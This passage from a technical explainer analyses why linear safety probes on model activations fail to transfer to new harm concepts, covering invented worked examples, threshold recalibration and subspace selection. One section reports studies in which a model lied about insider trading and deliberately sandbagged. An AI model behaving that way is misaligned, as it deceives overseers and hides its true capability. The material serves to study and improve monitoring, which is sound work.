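The following calculation uses an invented model of the activations, not measurements. Suppose that activations within each group vary around their average with normally distributed noise, which has a variance of 1 in every direction. Let $\delta$ be the average unsafe activation minus the average safe one for the new concept, and let $w$ be the probe's direction, with length 1. The unsafe scores are then $w\cdot\delta$ higher on average. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one has a mean of $w\cdot\delta$ and a variance of 2, so

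$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The dot product $w\cdot\delta$ is the length of $\delta$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The table shows the results for a $\delta$ of length 3. Recall is calculated with a new threshold that flags 1% of the new concept's safe prompts.

| Angle between $w$ and $\delta$ | $w\cdot\delta$ | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
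| 0° | 3.00 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 80° | 0.52 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |

At 60 degrees, the AUROC still looks good, but the alarm misses four out of five unsafe prompts. Beyond 90 degrees, the AUROC falls below 0.5, as it did for the early-layer truth probes on negated statements.

We can explain the angle by splitting each concept's difference into two perpendicular parts. One part has length 1.5 and is the same for every unsafe concept. The other has length 2.6, is specific to the concept, and is perpendicular to every other concept's specific part. The total length is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2.6^2} \approx 3$, as before.

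A difference-of-means probe trained equally on $K$ concepts points along the average of their differences. Averaging keeps the shared part at full length, but the specific parts point in different directions and shrink to a combined length of $2.6/\sqrt{K}$. On a new concept, only the shared part helps:

$$w\cdot\delta_{\text{new}} = \frac{1.5^2}{\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2.6^2/K}}$$

| Training concepts | AUROC on a new concept | AUROC on the training concepts |
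|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| No limit | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Training on more concepts improves transfer to new ones, but with diminishing returns and a ceiling of 0.86, because training on other concepts cannot reveal what is specific to a new one. Adding concepts also lowers this kind of probe's score on the concepts it was already trained on, even as its score on new ones improves.

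Directions for any two concepts in this example are about 75 degrees apart, although half the length of each is shared, so a large angle doesn't rule out a useful shared part. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) also reports 75 degrees between two directions in a real model, Gemma-2-9B-IT. One separates harmful requests from ordinary ones, and the other does the same for self-referential requests. The match with the invented numbers is a coincidence, and only one of those categories concerns harm.

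### What the calculation leaves out

Real noise differs between directions. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, prove the more general formula, which divides by the actual spread of the scores:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma\,w}}\right)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each group. A direction at a small angle to $\delta$ can still do badly if the activations vary a lot along it.

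The calculation also assumes that every prompt carries the signal. Hai and Li studied probes for social bias, where many sentences mention no demographic group at all. If only a share $\alpha$ of the examples carry the signal and the rest lie halfway between the two groups, the best possible AUROC is

$$\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

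where $s$ is the distance between the groups in units of noise. With $s = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, it falls from 0.98 to 0.80, even for a probe pointing in exactly the right direction. A new concept can therefore look harder than the training concepts because its prompts are vaguer.

The calculation also assumes that the team knows each average exactly. With 100 prompts per group and a noise variance of 1 in all 4,096 dimensions, the error in the estimated difference would have a length of about 9, three times the length of $\delta$. The probe would reach an AUROC of only about 0.75 on its own training concept. Estimation error matters less in real activations because most of their variation lies in far fewer directions. Ying and colleagues estimate the effective number of dimensions in their data at below 100, out of 8,192. With noise in only 100 dimensions, 100 prompts per group would give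 an AUROC of 0.97.

Finally, real concepts differ in how much of each is shared and how much is specific, and their specific parts needn't be at right angles. Phishing probably shares more with identity theft than with hate speech. In the steering experiment by Park and colleagues, categories ranked by how much their specific parts affected judgements of harm came in nearly the same order in all three models (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97). The differences between categories therefore probably didn't arise by chance in one model's training.

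### Tests that separate the causes

The table starts with the cheapest test. More than one cause may apply to the same failure.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is wrong for the new concept | Compare AUROC with accuracy at the old threshold | AUROC is high but accuracy is low |
| The model doesn't represent the concept in a form that a linear probe can read | Train a probe on the new concept at every layer | This probe fails too |
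| The team chose the wrong layer | Repeat the held-out-concept test at every layer | The old concepts transfer well at another layer |
| The probe learned a confound | Refit it on matched pairs from the old concepts | AUROC on the new concept rises |
| The concepts have no shared part | Compare the new concept's difference of means with the old ones | Each concept is readable, but the differences are at right angles, even with matched pairs |

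All of these tests use labelled examples of the new concept, so the team should confirm any improvement on another concept that it did not use in the diagnosis.

**Threshold.** In the invented model, suppose the training concept's safe prompts score 0 on average and its unsafe prompts score 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the safe prompts and 75% of the unsafe ones. If all prompts on a new concept score 2 points lower, the AUROC is still 0.98, but recall falls to 9%. If they all score 2 points higher, recall is nearly perfect, but the threshold flags 37% of the safe prompts.

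Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, using directions for detecting breaches of regulations. They fitted a difference of means in each of 20 regulatory domains and tested it in all the others. Average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. A threshold set to flag 5% of compliant cases in one domain flagged a median of 7% in another, but at least 26% in the worst 5% of domain pairs. Vocabulary alone was enough to classify most cases, with a word counter reaching 0.896, and removing the rule from the input made no difference to the detector. The result is therefore good evidence that a ranking can transfer when a threshold doesn't, but not that the direction represents compliance with a particular rule.

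Training a probe directly on the new concept shows whether the activations contain the information at all. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes trained to detect whether a model's answer is correct did worse on new kinds of data, especially long answers. Probes trained on each kind separately still worked, so the information was present, but its relation to the activations had changed.

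If the new probe fails as well, the team has to check that the test was large enough. When there is no signal, the standard deviation of AUROC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_u + n_s + 1}{12\,n_u\,n_s}}$$

for $n_u$ unsafe and $n_s$ safe test prompts. With 50 of each, this is 0.058, so a probe needs an AUROC of about 0.60 to beat chance at the 5% level in a one-sided test. A probe whose true AUROC is 0.60 would miss that mark about half the time. With 500 of each, 0.53 is enough. Hai and Li recommend calling an inconclusive bias audit "underpowered" instead of reporting that the model is unbiased, and the same applies to a missing harm concept. Even a large test can only rule out a linear representation at the layers and token positions that the team tried.

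A direction may fail on a new concept because different concepts can become readable at different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that probes for arithmetic and for counting cities in a list became accurate at much later layers than probes for simple facts. A team that chose its layer using simple facts might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent whether a sum is correct. Repeating the test at every layer reveals this mistake, but the team still has to choose the layer for the final held-out score using concepts other than the held-out ones.

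A confound and a missing shared part are the hardest causes to tell apart, because a confound behaves just like a concept-specific part. If the extra 2.6 units in the training data came from sentence structure instead of fraud, the new concept would still get 0.70. David and colleagues conclude something similar from their left-out datasets, describing probes as learning a mixture of intent and the surface features of the training data.

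Matched pairs can separate the two because they remove only the confound. In the invented example, if the 2.6 units came from the confound, matching would make the probe point along the shared part. Its AUROC would fall from 0.98 to 0.86 on fraud and rise from 0.70 to 0.86 on the new concept. If the 2.6 units were specific to fraud, matching would change neither score.

The team can look for a shared part directly by taking the dot product of two concepts' differences of means before scaling them to length 1. In the invented example this gives $1.5^2 = 2.25$, the squared length of the shared part, because the specific parts contribute nothing. Each concept again needs its own safe prompts, since using the same set for both would add to the dot product.

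The differences of means also vary less between training sets than the probe's weights do. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared five versions of each probe, trained on overlapping sets of questions. The median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.99 for the differences of means but only 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights. Even so, an angle between two differences of means needs to be compared with the angle that noise alone would produce. In the invented model, with 100 prompts per group and noise in 100 dimensions, two estimates of the same concept's difference would be about 35 degrees apart. The team can measure this baseline for its own data by splitting one concept's prompts in half and comparing the two estimates.

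The covariance-weighted cosine of Ying and colleagues is more informative than the ordinary cosine about why a probe fails on another concept's data. In their simulations, it explained at least 95% of the variation in transfer for each of five kinds of data, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%.

### A confound in the model's own answers

Matching the wording of prompts doesn't remove every confound. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that probes for correct, safe or unbiased answers follow how the model spreads its probability over possible answers. The paper defines an answer basin as all the texts that lead to the same answer, and its mass as their total probability. If a model answers 22 in 70% of its attempts at 17 + 5, however it gets there, the basin for 22 has a mass of 0.7.

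Their hypothesis predicts that a direction at the last token of the question should track how concentrated the answers are, measured as the probability that two independent attempts agree. For answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this is $0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54$. At the last token of an answer, a direction should track how probable that answer is compared with its alternatives. A correctness probe would then work because models usually give correct answers more probability, and it would fail on questions where they don't.

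Yu and colleagues trained two sets of correctness probes on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. They trained the first set on answer pairs in which the correct answer was much more probable than the wrong one, and the second on pairs in which it was much less probable. All the pairs were labeled correctly. On new questions about science, social bias and safety, every probe from the first set was more accurate than a baseline that picked the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, and every probe from the second set was less accurate than that baseline.

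More surprisingly, probes could learn to pick correct answers after training only on wrong ones. Yu and colleagues trained them on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the positive example. On the science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B then chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline. The gain was smaller on the safety questions, where the probe scored 61% and the baseline 55%. The baseline is rather weak, though, because it scores each answer's text separately, while the probabilities in the training data came from the model's choice among lettered options.

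Steering gave a similar result in Gemma-3-4B. A vector built from correct answers minus wrong ones favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when it was wrong. A probe for unsafe answers might therefore fail on exactly those questions where the model prefers an unsafe answer.

The experiments show that a probe will use answer probability when that separates the training labels, but the models may still represent correctness or safety separately. A probe trained only on questions where the model prefers the wrong answer can easily learn "less probable means correct", just as it can learn sentence length when prompts aren't matched for length.

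The effect was also smaller when a model reasoned freely about maths problems. The probe trained under the first condition chose a correct solution for 148 of 188 questions, and the probe trained under the second did so for 133. The probes chose from 128 sampled solutions, many of them correct, so the second could have scored 133 without recognising correctness. Most of the other experiments used multiple-choice questions, and none tested a probe for harmful requests.

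A team that studies unsafe answers can control for answer probability by balancing its training data so that, for each concept, the unsafe answer is the more probable one in half of the pairs. Answer probability alone then can't separate the labels.

### More concepts and mean differences

If the concepts share a direction but the probe also relies on features specific to its training concepts, the obvious remedy is to train on more concepts. In the invented model, going from one training concept to five raises the AUROC on a new concept from 0.70 to 0.80. The training concepts have to differ from each other, though, because five varieties of fraud would share many features specific to fraud, and averaging would cancel less of those features.

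Experiments by Sadhu and colleagues give some support to this. They pooled examples from several datasets of safety and compliance cases, fitted one difference of means, and tested it on a dataset they had left out. With ten pairs in total, the average AUROC was 0.556. Ten pairs from each of the other datasets gave 0.707, and all the available training data gave 0.728. Between 0.556 and 0.707, the training data became more varied but also ten times larger, and 20 pairs in total gave 0.615, so the contribution of variety alone is unclear.

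Their pooled direction scored 0.728, which a word counter matched, while separate directions fitted to each dataset averaged 0.849. When they left out every safety dataset or every compliance dataset, transfer between the two families was close to chance (0.55 and 0.48), so adding more datasets from one family may not help with the other.

Using the difference of means instead of the probe's weights is a less certain remedy. The difference of means has the advantage of being stable, but a direction can be stable because every training sample contains the same confound. The earlier example with two numbers per token shows that either choice can transfer better. The noise variances in that example were 4 and 0.25, the difference of means was $(1,1)$ and the covariance-corrected direction was $(0.25, 4)$. If a new concept changes only the first number, by 3, the difference of means scores 0.85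 and the corrected direction scores 0.60. If it changes only the second number, by 1, they score 0.63 and 0.91 respectively. The two approaches tied in Sim and Park's comparison on left-out benchmarks, so the choice between them has to be based on the results of the rotation over held-out concepts.

### Recalibration

If the ranking is good and only the threshold is wrong, a small amount of new data can fix it. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 on records of tool-using assistants. Resetting the threshold with about 14 labelled records raised the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.67 to 0.86. Adding more records improved the score only slightly.

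Setting a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate takes hundreds of safe prompts, so fourteen examples aren't enough. Safe prompts are easier to find than unsafe ones, and the team doesn't need unsafe examples to control false alarms. The safe prompts should come from the traffic that the alarm will monitor. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated instructions may have a very different false-positive rate on real users' messages.

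A single threshold may not suit every topic. For Fomin's probe, the best single threshold across all the left-out datasets was 0.01. Using it instead of 0.5 raised the F1 score from 0.793 to 0.848, but at least one dataset still needed a far higher threshold. Using a separate threshold for each topic would require the system to identify each message's topic first, which it could get wrong. Recalibration can't improve how the probe ranks messages, so it can't fix an AUROC near 0.5.

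### Selecting the part of the space that transfers

Subspace selection is meant to remove the training-specific part of a direction without training on more concepts. In the invented model, removing exactly that part would raise the score of a probe trained on one concept from 0.70 to 0.86 on a new concept, which is as good as training on unlimited concepts. But that part is hard to find without examples of the new concept.

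*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* describes one way to look for the cause of such a failure. The researchers trained probes at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B on 231 responses from role-play scenarios in which the model could lie, then tested them on three other datasets. In two, the model had traded on inside information and then had to report or confirm what it had done. In the third, it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

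They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the training activations vary most, and kept the top 100. For each of these components, a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring training examples and described how the two groups differed. It also rated twice, from 1 to 10, how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component got more than 6, and the researchers kept the 19 that got a 6 both times. They then trained the probe using only each example's scores on those 19 components.

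To measure how much improvement was possible, they also chose components one at a time using labels from the test dataset, but still trained the probe's weights only on role-play. This gives an upper estimate, because a team facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have those labels.

| Probe | AUROC on insider-trading reports | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
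| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset's own examples | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that a linear probe can detect both kinds of deception from the same 100 components, so a missing representation is not the main cause. The language model's selection closed 78% of the gap to the upper estimate for insider-trading reports but only 25% for sandbagging. On the third dataset, the original probe already reached 0.874, so there was little room to improve.

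The 19 components with the most variance did much worse than the selected ones on both datasets in the table, so the gain didn't come just from using fewer dimensions. The components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred about as badly as the full probe, as we would expect if those weights mostly reflected features specific to role-play.

The descriptions give some idea of what transferred. One component that helped on both datasets contrasted denying or deflecting with giving specific details, and the language model rated it 6. Another helpful component seemed to contrast talk of medical leave with talk of project status, and was rated only 3. A component whose description sounds specific to one setting may represent something more general, or it may have helped by chance.

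The method deserves more testing, but results from one model and one training dataset are limited evidence for relying on it. The researchers also didn't remove the selected components from the running model, so their descriptions of what each component represents are still guesses. Still, the gain for insider-trading reports is far larger than the average gain from any of Fomin's seven changes to training, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

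If the team can get even a few examples of the new concept, training on them may be better than trying to predict what will transfer. With two labelled pairs from a regulatory domain, Sadhu and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.888 in that domain. Ten pairs gave 0.939, and twenty gave 0.947. Those cases were easy, and a subtler harm would probably need more examples. A probe trained on such examples can also learn the concept-specific part, which is the only way to exceed the ceiling of 0.86 in the invented model.
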